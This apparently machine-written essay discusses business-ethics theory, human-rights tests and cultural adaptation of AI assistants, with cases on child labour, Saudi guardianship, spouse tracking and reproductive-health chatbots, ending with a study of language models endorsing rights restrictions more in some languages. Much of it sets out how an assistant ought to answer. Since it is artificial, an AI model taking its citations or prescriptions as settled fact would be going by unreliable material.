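Authenticity is a demanding condition because it requires people to approve of a norm as well as comply with it. The custom that kept Saudi wives at home in 2017 may have failed this condition, since most young husbands followed it while thinking that women should be free to work. Knowledge at Wharton's *Ethical Inspiration for Marketing Managers* reports that Dunfee and two colleagues applied the theory to bribery. Bribery could also fail the condition in places where people pay officials only because they see no alternative.

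Sometimes two authentic norms conflict although neither violates a hypernorm. Donaldson and Dunfee offered six rules of thumb for deciding which should have priority:

- A community's own norms govern dealings that take place entirely within it and don't seriously harm outsiders.
- If a community has a customary way of resolving conflicts between norms, people should use it, provided that it doesn't seriously harm outsiders.
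- The larger or more global the community that holds a norm, the more weight the norm deserves.
- Norms that protect the economic system on which a transaction depends take priority over norms that would damage it.
- When several norms conflict, a pattern of agreement among them counts in favour of the norms that fit it.
- A precise norm usually outranks a vague one.

### Child workers in Bangladesh

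OpenStax's *Ethics around the Globe* uses the clothing company Levi Strauss as an example of how businesses can negotiate such conflicts. Two of its suppliers in Bangladesh employed children under 14. Dismissing the children would have cost their families wages they relied on, and the children might have ended up in worse jobs.

Donaldson's test for conflicts of development seems to permit factory work at 12, since American factories employed many young children when the United States was poorer. The answer would then depend on whether such work violates a basic right. The International Labour Organization's 1973 convention on the minimum age for work sets a general minimum of 15 but lets countries with less developed economies and school systems start at 14.

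*Inverting Donaldson's Framework* (2015) considers what would follow if such conflicts arose because two economies interact rather than because one is at an earlier stage. That idea fits the factories well, because the prices foreign companies paid may have influenced whom the suppliers hired. Levi Strauss therefore could not treat child labour as simply a local custom.

Under Donaldson and Dunfee's theory, it would be hard to count local acceptance of child labour as authentic, because a 12-year-old has little say in the norm and can't easily leave the community. Opposition to child labour is widespread enough to suggest a hypernorm, but people who agree on the principle still disagree about the age. If a manager decides that some work at 13 falls within moral free space, the priority rules give her mixed guidance. Local norms have priority if she treats the factory as a purely local business,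 but its customers are abroad. The global norm also comes from a larger community, and "nobody under 14" is more precise than "children should help to support their families", both of which count in its favour.

Levi Strauss found a better option than dismissing the children or leaving them at work. Its suppliers agreed to keep paying them while they went to school and to offer them jobs when they turned 14, and the company paid for their tuition, books and uniforms. An assistant asked to write a work schedule for 12-year-olds could follow this example. It should decline but offer to help plan an arrangement that keeps the families' income and gets the children into school.

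### How to recognise a hypernorm

The most common criticism of the theory is that it leaves hypernorms underspecified. Donaldson and Dunfee list eleven types of evidence that a principle is a hypernorm, such as consistency with the major religions, support from global business organisations and backing in the laws of many countries. They also list three types of counter-evidence. They thought these lists would be relatively easy to apply. Scherer (2015), in *Can Hypernorms Be Justified?*, replies that their own examples rely heavily on personal judgement. He asks why there should be eleven types of evidence and not ten or twelve, and how to weigh a religious teaching against an industry standard when they conflict. He also points out that powerful interests shape many of these sources, so agreement among the sources may not show that a norm is justified.

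The vagueness matters in practice. *Social Contract Theory and Gender Discrimination* (Mayer and Cava, 1995) applied the theory as it then stood to companies operating in countries hostile to equality between the sexes, and found no hypernorm that condemned even blatant discrimination where local norms tolerated it. Four years later, in their book, Donaldson and Dunfee gave international standards of non-discrimination priority over the Saudi laws and customs that then barred women from driving. They had developed the theory by then, but a manager who relied on hypernorms in the 1990s could have defended either conclusion.

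Scherer's remedy is to test proposed norms through argument under fair procedures, but this again raises the question of who may take part. A more modest remedy is to publish a list of core principles before a hard case arises. Publishing the principles doesn't make them correct, but the developer would be less likely to settle on a hypernorm because it suits her market.

### The human-rights test

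Human rights law offers a more exact procedure for deciding when local circumstances justify an exception. Some rights are absolute, including freedom from torture and slavery. Governments may limit others, such as free speech and privacy, if they can meet four conditions:

1. The limit has a legal basis, in a rule that people can find and understand.
2. It serves a legitimate aim, such as protecting public health or other people's rights.
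3. It is necessary, which usually means that no milder measure would achieve the aim.
4. It is proportionate, so that the benefit justifies the harm.

Protecting local morality can be a legitimate reason to restrict speech. A British court convicted Richard Handyside under obscenity law for publishing *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a Danish book for schoolchildren with a frank section on sex, although it was on sale in several other European countries. In 1976 the European Court of Human Rights let the conviction stand, reasoning that Europe had no uniform conception of morals and that national authorities were better placed to assess local needs.

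Local morality counted for less in 1981, when the same court ruled on Jeffrey Dudgeon's challenge to Northern Ireland's ban on sex between men. The court accepted that many people there sincerely thought homosexuality immoral, but ruled that their disapproval could not by itself justify making private acts between consenting adults a crime. The ban affected the most intimate part of Dudgeon's life, while people offended by homosexuality could avoid it altogether.

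A company doesn't usually break human rights law by declining to discuss a subject, but a developer can still apply the test that the law sets for governments. She can publish the rule in place of a legal basis, state what the adaptation is for, look for the mildest version that would work, and ask whether it is worth what users lose. The third condition, necessity, will often be the most useful. If people in a country find a frank answer about sex offensive, for instance, giving a more formal answer is a milder measure than refusing to answer.

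### Protecting a group and restricting its members

In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), the Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka separated two kinds of claim that a minority group might make. "External protections" guard the group against decisions by the larger society, for example by giving it control over its land or schooling in its own language. "Internal restrictions" limit the freedom of the group's own members to question its customs. Kymlicka thought liberals should support some external protections, because they can make groups more equal, but should generally reject internal restrictions. As an example of an internal restriction, he cited a Pueblo community in the United States that denied housing benefits to members who had become Protestants.

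The distinction between protecting a community from outsiders and restricting its own members is useful for requests about AI. A community might ask a developer to stop an assistant from reproducing its sacred songs for outsiders, to protect against people who would exploit them. If it also wanted the assistant to hide information about other religions from its own members, it would be restricting those members. Some requests do both, as common ownership of land does. It stops outsiders from buying an indigenous community's land, but Kymlicka acknowledged that members also lose the chance to borrow money against their share.

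Kymlicka didn't think liberals could impose their principles on a minority whenever they judged that it restricted its own members unjustly. Likewise, an assistant can answer a member's questions about other religions without urging him to leave his own.

### Six questions in order

A developer can combine these ideas into questions that she asks about any proposed adaptation:

1. Does it engage a core principle? If not, the assistant can follow the local norm, or the user's own wishes if they differ.
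2. Who bears the cost? A user can accept a cost to herself more easily than she can accept one on somebody else's behalf.
3. Did the people who bear the cost consent to it?
4. Can they leave, or get what they need elsewhere, without serious loss?
5. Does the adaptation conceal a fact that somebody needs in order to make a decision?
6. Does the system describe the norm or endorse it?

Most adaptations need only the first question, whether a core principle is involved. If one is, and the people the adaptation disadvantages haven't agreed to it or can't refuse it, it has to pass the human-rights test. An adaptation is easier to justify when those people consent and can refuse, but the developer should still check whether facts were hidden from them. An assistant can describe any norm accurately, but it should endorse only norms compatible with its core principles.

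Consent is often the hardest of these to establish. In her commentary on *Crossing Cultural Barriers*, a case about informed consent in developing countries, Muskavitch observes that in some communities the elders make important decisions for everyone. A researcher has reason to respect their authority, but also to support members with less power, who may be women. She can often do both by seeking the elders' permission and then asking each participant privately. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that AI should follow standards people could fairly agree on, and that societies need social and political conditions in which people can agree freely.

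### Three cases

Modest dress in images is an easy case because it hardly involves a core principle. A clinic in Oman asks an image generator for pictures for a diabetes leaflet, and the people in them wear long, loose clothes, with headscarves on most of the women. Patients who dress differently see fewer people like themselves, but the clinic can ask for other pictures, and the leaflet conceals nothing about diabetes. The case would be different if the generator left women out, because that would suggest they shouldn't appear at all. In 2012 the furniture company IKEA removed women from photographs in its Saudi catalogue, then expressed regret after a Swedish newspaper reported it.

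A harder case is a private religious school that wants a study assistant for pupils aged 14 to 16 but doesn't want it to discuss contraception. Access to information about one's own health is a plausible core principle, and any harm from withholding it falls on the pupils. Their parents consented by choosing the school, but the pupils may not have agreed. A day pupil with a phone and a clinic nearby can find the information elsewhere, while a boarder without a phone may have nobody to ask. In Kymlicka's terms, the school may be protecting a minority's way of life from the surrounding society while restricting what the minority's own children can learn.

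European law doesn't settle the matter. On the day of the Handyside judgment, the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Danish parents who objected to compulsory sex education in state schools. It held that the state could require such lessons if teachers presented the information objectively and didn't try to indoctrinate children. But it noted that parents could choose private schools, which leaves open how much a private school may omit.

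Helping parents raise their children in a religion is a legitimate aim, and the developer can look for the mildest restriction that serves it. The assistant could leave contraception out of its biology lessons. If a pupil asked about it, the assistant could say that the school had chosen not to cover the subject in those lessons and that a doctor could answer her question. It shouldn't pretend not to understand her or tell her that contraception doesn't work. A pupil who thinks she is pregnant or who reports abuse should get direct help, whatever the school prefers.

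Some parents will say that this compromise undermines what they teach at home by sending pupils to a doctor, and some health workers will say that pupils need the information before they have an emergency. The health workers' argument is stronger at a boarding school where pupils have no other source. The parents have a better claim at a day school, because their children can learn about contraception in many other places.

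An employer who keeps his workers' passports clearly violates a core principle. A company in Qatar wants its assistant for migrant workers to tell any worker who asks how to get his passport back that employers there customarily keep passports and that it is disrespectful to ask. Almost any list of core principles includes freedom from forced labour, and the International Labour Organization treats the retention of identity documents as an indicator of forced labour. The practice harms the worker, who can't easily leave without his passport. Qatari law forbids the employer to keep it unless the worker has requested this in writing, so the reply would endorse the practice and conceal a fact he needs. The company might have his signed request, but he may have signed it because he was in debt to a recruiter and afraid to lose his job.

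The assistant can still adapt to him by replying in Nepali, using polite forms, and warning him that a direct demand may anger his employer. It should also tell him what the law says and where he can complain.

### Whether the questions favour liberal values

Some critics would say that the questions are not neutral. Asking whether people consented and can leave assumes that individuals should choose their own commitments, but many people believe they inherit duties to their parents, their community or God. In *Rethinking Multiculturalism* (2000), Bhikhu Parekh similarly argues that Kymlicka judges other cultures by a liberal idea of autonomy. Counting harms person by person can also miss what a family or religious community loses when its members drift away.

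A developer can answer part of this objection by counting those losses. The Lucknow parents' grief over their son's marriage is a real loss, and an assistant that ignored it would misunderstand his problem. But if his parents' wishes and his own can't both prevail, the questions favour his, because he is the one who would have to live in the marriage or without it. His parents might reasonably reply that in their family a marriage joins two households, so they have to live with it too. That supports giving them a say, but a veto based on his fiancée's caste is much harder to justify, since she also has a claim to be treated as an equal.

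In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), the political theorist Chandran Kukathas argues that a community may live by illiberal rules as long as its members are free to leave, even if they would lose a great deal by going. On that view, the religious school would have wide freedom to decide what its assistant leaves out. The weakness of his approach is that a community can make its members less able to leave, for example by giving them little education or no money of their own. Kukathas accepts this risk because he worries more about giving a central authority the power to reform communities it disapproves of. A company whose assistant talks to hundreds of millions of people should also take that worry seriously.

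Other critics think the questions allow too much. They would want the assistant to condemn caste prejudice whenever it comes up, because a calm description can make the practice seem respectable. That is a good reason for the assistant to answer plainly when the man in Lucknow asks what it thinks of caste, but a weaker reason to lecture him when he asks for help with a letter to his father, since he has already decided to marry outside his caste.

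## An assistant for women where gender equality is contested

A women's charity is planning an Arabic-language assistant for women in Saudi Arabia, where law and custom give a male guardian authority over his adult female relatives. A woman's guardian is usually her father, though her husband takes over some of the role when she marries. In 2019 the government stopped requiring a guardian's permission for several things, including foreign travel. It kept other requirements, such as having a guardian conclude a woman's marriage contract, and some families still enforce rules that the state has dropped.

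The charity wants the assistant to treat women as men's equals, whatever the local norm is. It expects five kinds of request. Two are from men, who may use the assistant because the charity can't check who is typing. In each case the assistant could defer to the norm, impose an outsider's answer, or adapt to the situation while keeping the charity's principle.

| Request | Reply that defers | Reply that imposes | Reply that adapts |
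|---|---|---|---|
| May I refuse this marriage? | Your father knows what is best for you. | Refuse, and leave home if he insists. | The law requires your consent. What happens when you say no to him? |
| I'm not married. What contraception is there? | That is a matter for married women. | Your sex life is nobody's business but yours. | A medical answer, with advice on keeping the conversation private |
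| How do I get permission to travel? | A polite letter to her father | You need nobody's permission, so go. | What the law now says, and what he might still do |
| Help me persuade my daughter to leave school. | A speech about a daughter's duties | Your views are backward. | No speech, but help with whatever is worrying him |
| How can I follow my wife's movements? | Instructions for tracking her phone | You are an abuser. | No secret tracking, but help with talking to her |

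### Refusing a marriage

A 23-year-old woman in Saudi Arabia tells an assistant that her father has accepted a cousin's proposal on her behalf, and asks whether she may refuse. The country's 2022 Personal Status Law requires her consent. In 2005 the Grand Mufti, the country's most senior cleric, declared that forcing a woman to marry was against Islamic law. If the assistant told her to trust her father, it would attribute more authority to him than the state or the Mufti does.

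Her legal right doesn't make refusing safe. In 2017 Dina Ali Lasloom, a 24-year-old Saudi who was reportedly escaping a forced marriage, reached Manila airport before relatives took her back to Riyadh. Research on domestic violence has found that danger often rises when a woman leaves. Telling the 23-year-old to refuse and walk out would expose her to risks that the charity doesn't share.

The assistant should first state her right to refuse the marriage, so that she doesn't mistake advice about safety for advice about what she owes her father. It can then ask what happened the last time she or a sister said no to him. If he shouted but then gave way, she might refuse him directly or ask an aunt to do it. If he locked the sister in her room, it would be better to gain time, perhaps by asking to finish her degree before any engagement. The assistant can tell her how to report abuse to the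 authorities, and warn her that officials may try to reconcile her with the family she fears. The assistant doesn't know her father, so she has to judge whether to refuse now, wait, or go through with the marriage.

Some feminists will object that so much caution helps fathers control their daughters. If the assistant described the worst outcome to every woman who asked, many would obey fathers who had never threatened them. The warnings should therefore depend on what each woman reports, and a woman who says her father is only stubborn should get help arguing with him.

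### Permission to travel

Another Saudi woman wants to attend a conference in Jordan and asks how to get her guardian's permission. Since August 2019, women aged 21 or older have not needed that permission to get a passport or travel abroad. An assistant that drafted a respectful letter to her father without telling her this would be treating an abolished rule as still in force. In Iran, however, a married woman would generally need her husband's consent to get a passport, though some wives have a standing consent written into their marriage contracts. The assistant needs the woman's age and country before it can answer, and in Iran her marital status.

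The assistant should also tell the Saudi woman that her father can still make trouble, for instance by reporting her to the police as missing. She may decide to ask his permission anyway, to keep the peace. An assistant can help her write the letter asking for it, and it can help an Iranian wife with the consent form. This helps the women get past an unjust rule, which is different from helping someone else enforce it, and refusing on principle would only leave them both at home.

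Apple and Google faced a version of this problem in 2019 with Absher, a Saudi interior ministry app. Absher wasn't an AI system; it carried out rules set by the ministry. People used it to renew documents and pay traffic fines, but a guardian could also use it to grant or withdraw a woman's permission to travel, and could get a text message when she used her passport at the border. After journalists drew attention to these travel controls that February, the American senator Ron Wyden and several human-rights groups called on the two companies to act. Google concluded that the app didn't break its rules, and both companies kept it in their stores.

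The case for removing Absher was that it made guardianship faster and more thorough, since a father could stop his daughter from travelling without visiting an office. But removal would have left the law in place and taken away services that women used too. Some women found the app easier than paper forms, and others used it to get around their guardians. Two sisters, Maha and Wafa al-Subaie, said they had used their father's phone to give themselves permission before they fled to Georgia that April. The companies could also have asked the ministry to drop only the travel functions, which would have met the main objection with less harm to women. The government ended the permission rule for women over 21 a few months later.

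Like Absher, an assistant can record a guardian's decision, but it can also tell a woman that her guardian was right. The charity therefore needs stricter standards than an app store.

### Requests from a father and a husband

A father wants his 16-year-old daughter to leave school and help at home, and he asks the assistant for arguments that will persuade her. He has already decided, unlike the father who asked whether a 13-year-old girl should stay in school, and his daughter isn't in the conversation. Saudi law doesn't support him, since the 2014 child protection law lists interrupting a child's education among the forms of abuse and neglect. Custom is a weak justification too, because women make up about half of Saudi university students.

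The assistant should decline to write the arguments, explain why in one sentence, and ask what has changed at home. If the girl's mother is ill, the family may need paid help or a cousin for a few months. If men have harassed the girl on her way to school, she may need another route or another school. Calling her father backward would probably end the conversation, along with any good it might have done her. But if he ignores the question and keeps asking for better wording, the assistant can't help him further.

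The husband's request is harder to judge. He says he wants to track his wife's phone because she has just started driving and he worries. Many couples share their locations, but he could also want to know whether she has visited her sister against his orders. Saudi authorities announced in 2018 that spying on a spouse's phone could bring a fine and up to a year in prison, so the assistant has both a legal and a moral reason to refuse to help with hidden tracking.

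He may reply that she has agreed. The assistant can't check, and a wife who depends on her husband for money may not feel able to refuse. It could explain only how she can set up sharing on her own phone, in a form she can see and switch off. That wouldn't protect a woman whose husband takes her phone, but it would keep the assistant from helping him set up sharing without her knowledge.

If the wife wrote instead, because she suspected that her husband was tracking her, the assistant should help her find out and warn her that switching a tracker off may alert him. Organisations that support abused women give similar advice, and some suggest using a friend's phone to look for help.

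### Okin and her critics

All these replies rest on the assumption that an organisation with its own view of women's equality may legitimately advise Saudi families. Feminists have argued over that assumption for decades, most famously in response to Susan Moller Okin's essay "Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?" (1997). Okin objected to governments granting special rights to cultural groups without asking what happens to the women in them. She argued that men's control of women is one of the main aims of most cultures, and that much of this control takes place at home, where outsiders rarely see it. She therefore thought Will Kymlicka's rule against internal restrictions would miss much of this control, because a community can give women every formal civil right and still bring up its girls to serve their brothers.

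Okin proposed giving women, especially younger women, a say in any negotiation over group rights, because older women had often come to help enforce the customs. Her most disputed remark was that women in a strongly patriarchal minority might be better off if its culture died out or, preferably, changed to support their equality.

The anthropologist Lila Abu-Lughod's essay "Do Muslim Women Really Need Saving?" (2002) criticized the American government for presenting the war in Afghanistan as partly a fight for women's rights. She compared this with British rule in Egypt, where Lord Cromer condemned the veil while opposing votes for women in England. She argued that blaming Afghan women's suffering on their culture diverted attention from decades of war in which the United States had taken part. She also objected to the assumption that women everywhere would want the life their rescuers had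 in mind. Abu-Lughod still wanted outsiders to work for a more just world alongside women whose aims might differ from theirs.

Uma Narayan, an Indian-born philosopher, showed that people can apply cultural explanations unevenly. In *Dislocating Cultures* (1997), she compared dowry murders in India with killings of women by their partners in the United States and estimated that the two were about equally common relative to population. Yet Americans who explained the Indian deaths by Hindu tradition never blamed Christianity for the American ones. Narayan wasn't excusing the murders. She also rejected the charge that Indian feminists had merely absorbed Western ideas, since her own feminism began at home, with her mother's complaints about how her in-laws treated her.

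These arguments count against the replies in the table that impose. "Leave home if he insists" treats a woman's family only as a source of danger, although they may also give her income, company and protection from other people. Okin's argument counts against the replies that defer. If a ministry or a council of elders asked the charity to make the assistant respect guardianship, Okin would want to know which women had taken part in the decision. The two sides disagree more when a woman says she is content with the rule.

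### When a woman agrees with the rule

Suppose a woman asks for help writing a letter to request her father's permission, and adds that she thinks it right for him to decide. Nussbaum would ask whether this is an adaptive preference. Her *Women and Human Development* describes severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who didn't think of their condition as an injustice until a government programme encouraged them to, so their earlier lack of complaint was poor evidence of what they were owed.

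Narayan distrusted this kind of diagnosis. In "Minds of Their Own" (2002), she argued that Westerners tend to picture women in other cultures either as prisoners, who submit to everything because they have to, or as dupes, who accept it all. She contrasted both pictures with the women of a secluded Sufi community in Delhi. Some of these women disliked their veils but wore them as a deliberate bargain, accepting the drawbacks in return for respect and better marriage prospects.

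Serene Khader tries to keep what is right in both views. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she calls a preference adaptive only if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions that were bad for their flourishing, and they would probably give it up if they could think it over in better conditions. Khader argues that people with such preferences can still make choices. A mother who eats last may hate doing so but have decided that a quarrel would be worse for her. Adaptation also usually affects only some of what a person wants. A wife may leave decisions about travel to her husband but fight him over their daughter's schooling. Khader concludes that anyone who wants to help a woman should deliberate with her about her preferences, and that her options often need to change more than her preferences do.

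Asking a father's opinion about a trip doesn't obviously conflict with anyone's flourishing. The assistant can write the letter and mention once that the law no longer requires it. If the woman wrote that she deserved a beating for going out alone, all three of Khader's conditions would probably hold, and the assistant should tell her that nobody deserves that.

Deliberating well is harder for a model than avoiding offence. Hua, Daruka and colleagues (2026), in *OpenBloom*, asked 34 people, mostly women studying at an American university, to pick articles about reproductive health and answer multiple-choice questions that an OpenAI model wrote about them. Eight participants also joined focus groups, and all eight preferred thoughtful questions to flat corrections, which tend to make people defensive. The model's questions offended almost nobody, but participants complained that many just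 turned sentences from the article into questions. Some questions about contraception assumed that a woman decides alone. (The paper reports survey answers from 120 participants in one place and 34 in another, so its averages need caution.)

A focus group participant recalled her mother telling her to wash her hair during her period because menstruation made her dirty. The participant knew the belief was false but still followed the custom as part of her culture. An assistant applying Khader's test would not challenge the habit, since it does her no harm and she has already thought about it.

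### The women's convention and its reservations

The charity could also appeal to international law. The UN General Assembly adopted the Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination Against Women (CEDAW) in 1979, and nearly every country has joined it. The convention requires governments to secure women's free choice of husband, equal freedom of movement, and access to family planning advice, and to reduce the number of girls who drop out of school.

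Article 5 goes further, requiring governments to take measures to modify "social and cultural patterns of conduct" so as to end practices based on the idea that either sex is inferior or on stereotyped roles for men and women. This duty applies equally in Denmark and Saudi Arabia. It binds governments and doesn't authorise a chatbot to re-educate its users, but an assistant that wrote the father's speech about a daughter's duties would be working against the article.

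Many states joined the convention with reservations, some of them very broad. Saudi Arabia declared in 2000 that it had no obligation to observe any term that contradicted Islamic law, without saying which terms did. The convention forbids reservations incompatible with its object and purpose, and several European governments objected on that ground. Their objections had little practical effect because nobody had the power to strike out the reservation. Bangladesh entered reservations based on Islamic law when it joined in 1984. Pakistan made its membership subject to its constitution. The United States signed the treaty but hasn't ratified it, and Iran's Guardian Council blocked a bill to join.

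India declared that it would apply Article 5 and the main article on marriage in line with its policy of not interfering in any community's personal affairs without that community's "initiative and consent". Okin's question about who speaks for a group applies directly here. If a community's leaders are men, their consent doesn't reliably show whether its women want a change in marriage law.

A reservation records what a government was willing to promise other governments. It is not evidence of whether the country's women wanted the rights in question, but it does affect what they can rely on. An assistant that told a Saudi woman that CEDAW entitled her to marry without a guardian would mislead her about what a Saudi court would do. It could instead say that her country has joined the convention with a broad exception for Islamic law, and then explain the domestic rules she can use.

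### Contraception and the reproductive-health chatbots

An unmarried woman in Saudi Arabia who asks about contraception runs a particular risk, because sex outside marriage is a crime there and a hostile relative could use her message against her. If she had sex yesterday, she also needs to know right away that emergency pills work best when taken early. The assistant should answer the medical question without asking why she wants to know, which also suits the many women who take the pill for painful periods.

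Researchers have tried chatbots on similar subjects in parts of South Asia where families restrict women even without a Saudi-style guardianship law. Shahnawaz, Shafique and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Around Stigma*, first held six workshops with 30 students at a public women's college in a poor, conservative part of Lahore, Pakistan. They then built a menstrual-health chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It wrote Urdu in Latin letters, as the students did when texting, and drew on a gynaecologist's answers. It ran on WhatsApp because cheap Pakistani data packages cover WhatsApp but not general web browsing. Thirteen women aged 18 to 22 used it for two weeks and exchanged 403 messages with it.

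When they were alone with the chatbot, the women asked about subjects that hadn't come up in the workshops, including pregnancy, menopause and urinary infections. Several used it to check what their families had told them. After the chatbot contradicted the common belief that taking painkillers for period pain is harmful, one woman took one for the first time, choosing a brand she already knew.

The participants had privacy concerns that a developer in California might not foresee. Six of the 13 shared a phone with a mother or sister. One archived the conversation, one deleted each message as soon as she had read it, and another deleted the whole chat when the study ended. A participant with her own phone said she would adjust her questions depending on whether a man or a woman might read them. The researchers and a doctor read the logs throughout the study to catch dangerous advice. A Saudi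 user's messages could also be read both by relatives who share her phone and by people checking the logs, so the charity should tell her who can see her messages and how to delete them.

The study also found advice that ignored where women live. Before the team built its own chatbot, one student reported that Snapchat's assistant had suggested a walk at night, which is dangerous where she lives. Another asked ChatGPT about period pain and got suggestions such as lying under a tree, though women there have little private outdoor space. The team's own chatbot made a subtler mistake. Many Pakistanis classify foods and medicines as "hot" or "cold" according to their supposed effect on the body. When a user asked whether "warm" dental medicine had caused her bleeding, the chatbot took the word literally and said that medicines aren't warm. The study had 13 volunteers and lasted two weeks, which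 is enough to show that women will ask a chatbot such questions, but not whether their health or freedom improved.

*Kya family planning after marriage hoti hai?* (Deva, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) analyses a larger set of conversations from Mumbai, consisting of 2,118 questions and answers from about three months of chatbot testing. The Myna Mahila Foundation, a women's health organisation, had built the chatbot on an early version of GPT-4. It mixed Hindi and English and answered in the role of an experienced female gynaecologist. The 18 women the paper describes as participants were all married. Because Myna paid the testers to think up questions and sometimes helped them do so, the logs are better evidence of what women could ask than of what they would ask unprompted.

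One tester wrote that she wanted only a boy and asked for methods. The chatbot replied that no technique was scientifically proven and that family planning wasn't for choosing a child's sex. The answer was correct, but it didn't mention that Indian law bans sex selection or ask whether anyone was pressuring her. In *Socheton* (Sultana, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025), a woman in Bangladesh describes such pressure. When she was expecting a second daughter, her mother-in-law wanted her divorced. She begged to keep the baby, but her family arranged an abortion at home that left her struggling to conceive again. A user who asks how to have a son may be afraid of what will happen if she has a daughter, and an assistant should leave room for her to say so.

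The Mumbai chatbot was also unreliable on the law. When asked the right age to first have sex, it said the legal age varied between 16 and 18 from country to country, but the age of consent in India is 18. When asked how a girl of 15 could manage family planning, it didn't mention the law. Myna then added more local legal information.

An answer from the foundation's chatbot, Myna Bolo, reported in *Beyond the Rubric* (2025), comes closer to what the Saudi charity needs. A user asked whether she could breastfeed in public. The chatbot first told her that it was her right and that no Indian law specifically forbade it, then suggested a shawl as an option if she felt shy. *Beyond the Rubric* lists this exchange among cases where HealthBench, a widely used test of medical chatbots, applied standards that didn't fit the culture.

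### When users ask for religious conformity

Some of the pressure to adapt came from the users. A tester in Mumbai asked what to do if her religion prohibited surgery, meaning sterilisation. The chatbot listed condoms, pills and other methods without disputing the prohibition, warned that natural methods could be less effective, and suggested that she consult both a religious leader and a doctor. Someone else asked about family planning among Muslims. The chatbot called it necessary in every community and described sterilisation as permissible in Islam. Deva and colleagues thought it had handled both questions diplomatically, but added that medical advice should come first when a belief is harmful. The second reply gave no religious source, however, and many Muslim jurists object to permanent sterilisation, which shows that a chatbot can misstate a religion while trying to respect it.

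Users in Bangladesh asked for more. Sultana and colleagues interviewed 41 villagers near the town of Jessore, 24 of them women. Twelve women said they needed permission from a husband or the male head of the family before seeing a doctor, though no guardianship statute was involved. Two female relatives pulled women out of the group discussions and accused the researcher of making them shameless. In three groups, people discussed a textbook chapter with a transgender character that protesters had torn up in January 2024, and they wanted health material to respect local religious feeling. (The paper dates these interviews to 2021–23, so one of its dates must be wrong.)

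In response, the team designed Socheton, an app whose users could report information they thought false or language they thought indecent. Doctors and health workers would judge the information, moderators elected by the community would judge the language, and AI would suggest corrections to both. The researchers showed a prototype to 28 people, 20 of them women. It had no live server or moderators, so they tested people's opinions of the idea rather than how it would work.

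Six of the 28 wanted local mosques involved. Others worried about who would be in charge. Nine feared that users would flood the system with reports, and one of them asked how the AI would protect minority views if some users reported medical content and others reported religious content. A doctor said that the men who attacked the textbook had used their standing as educated Muslims to intimidate the whole country, and that no app could change that without a social movement and new policies. One woman pointed out that learning from the app would do her little good while her husband ruled the bedroom and her father-in-law ruled the house.

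Sultana and colleagues share the fear of a "conservative mob culture", yet they recommend "making peace" with religious sensitivities and working with mosques. Shahnawaz and colleagues reject the phrase "making peace". They admit that a private chatbot may reinforce the idea that menstruation is unmentionable, but say they are working within the taboo to loosen it. The Bangladeshi design would let a community's majority decide which words a woman may read about her own body, while the Pakistani one let each woman ask in private and kept the medical answers with a gynaecologist. The Pakistani approach is safer for an assistant that supports women under guardianship, because the people most likely to report a reply as indecent include the relatives a user is hiding it from.

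The Pakistani designers adapted to users' religious views where they could do so without depriving anyone of information. Urdu verbs show the speaker's sex, and the chatbot happened to use feminine forms. One student said she had hesitated until she noticed them, because she wasn't sure whether she was talking to a man. The team now recommends presenting such a chatbot as a female helper, but admits that this may hide that it isn't human. The Saudi assistant could also use feminine grammar, as long as it tells users that it is a program and that men may have access to its logs.

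### Restating rights in local terms

The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry used the word "vernacularisation" for the way activists translate international rights into terms that make sense locally. In *Human Rights and Gender Violence* (2006) she described the people who do this work, often lawyers or staff of women's organisations who know both the UN's language and that of their own communities. She and the sociologist Peggy Levitt later found that some groups barely changed the imported idea, while others blended it with local institutions. In western India, for example, village women ran informal courts where they used rights language and social pressure to settle domestic abuse cases.

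Merry argued that few people accept a right that sounds foreign, but that a right that fits local ideas too comfortably may no longer challenge anyone's power. Morocco's 2004 family code reform illustrates this dilemma. After years of campaigning by women's groups, the king presented the changes with citations from the Qur'an and the sayings of the Prophet. The new code ended a wife's legal duty to obey her husband and allowed an adult woman to marry without a guardian. It kept the rule that a daughter inherits half as much as a son, which most scholars regard as explicit in the Qur'an.

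An assistant vernacularises whenever it answers a question about rights in religious or family terms. Telling the 23-year-old that Islamic law, according to the Grand Mufti, forbids her father to force her into marriage restates her right in full and gives her something to say to him. Telling her that a wise father listens to his daughter sounds gentler but weakens the right, because it leaves the decision to him. Likewise, when the husband wants to track his wife, the assistant protects her by telling him "you may not do this without her agreement", not by advising him that "a loving husband trusts his wife".

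Religious arguments may also not suit the user. Saudi Arabia has a Shia minority for whom the Grand Mufti has no authority, millions of foreign workers of many faiths, and some citizens who have privately stopped believing. The assistant can start from the law and add religious arguments if the woman brings up religion or says that her father will listen to nothing else.

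## Building the adaptation and testing whether the principles hold

Once the Saudi charity has decided how its assistant should answer, it has to get a model to answer that way as reliably in Arabic as in English. It can write "treat women as men's equals" into the standing instructions, but a model may follow an instruction in one language and stray from it in another. Someone who reads only the English replies won't notice if the Arabic ones are wrong. The charity therefore needs to know how each method of adaptation changes a model's answers, and to have a test that would show when the model has stopped following a principle.

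### Human rights in eight languages

Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, tested whether a model's support for rights holds when the language changes. They had GPT-4.1 write 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right for the sake of some benefit. The scenarios cover 24 articles of the Universal Declaration. Each article has a mild and a severe restriction, and each restriction is set in ordinary times, during civil unrest and after a natural disaster. One mild scenario requires young people finishing their education to do three months of paid community service, while a severe one has security forces detain people without charge on secret intelligence. The researchers used Google Translate to translate the English texts into Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Romanian, Russian, Spanish and Zulu.

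Eleven models then evaluated whether the government's action was acceptable, once with a number from 1 (strong rejection) to 5 (strong endorsement) and once in a paragraph, which GPT-4.1 graded on the same scale. Unless stated otherwise, the results below come from the paragraphs, since they are closer to what users of an assistant read.

The models endorsed restrictions least in English and Spanish, slightly more in Romanian, Zulu, Arabic and Russian, and clearly more in Chinese and Hindi. GPT-3.5 Turbo varied most, from just below neutral in Spanish (2.82) to near-total endorsement in Hindi (4.6). The team also wrote scenarios based on 14 articles of the European Convention on Human Rights and ran them in four languages to check whether the pattern depended on the Universal Declaration.

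| Average endorsement, 1 to 5 | English | Romanian | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.07 | 2.20 | 2.24 | 2.55 |
| GPT-4o | 2.82 | 2.87 | 3.07 | 3.18 |
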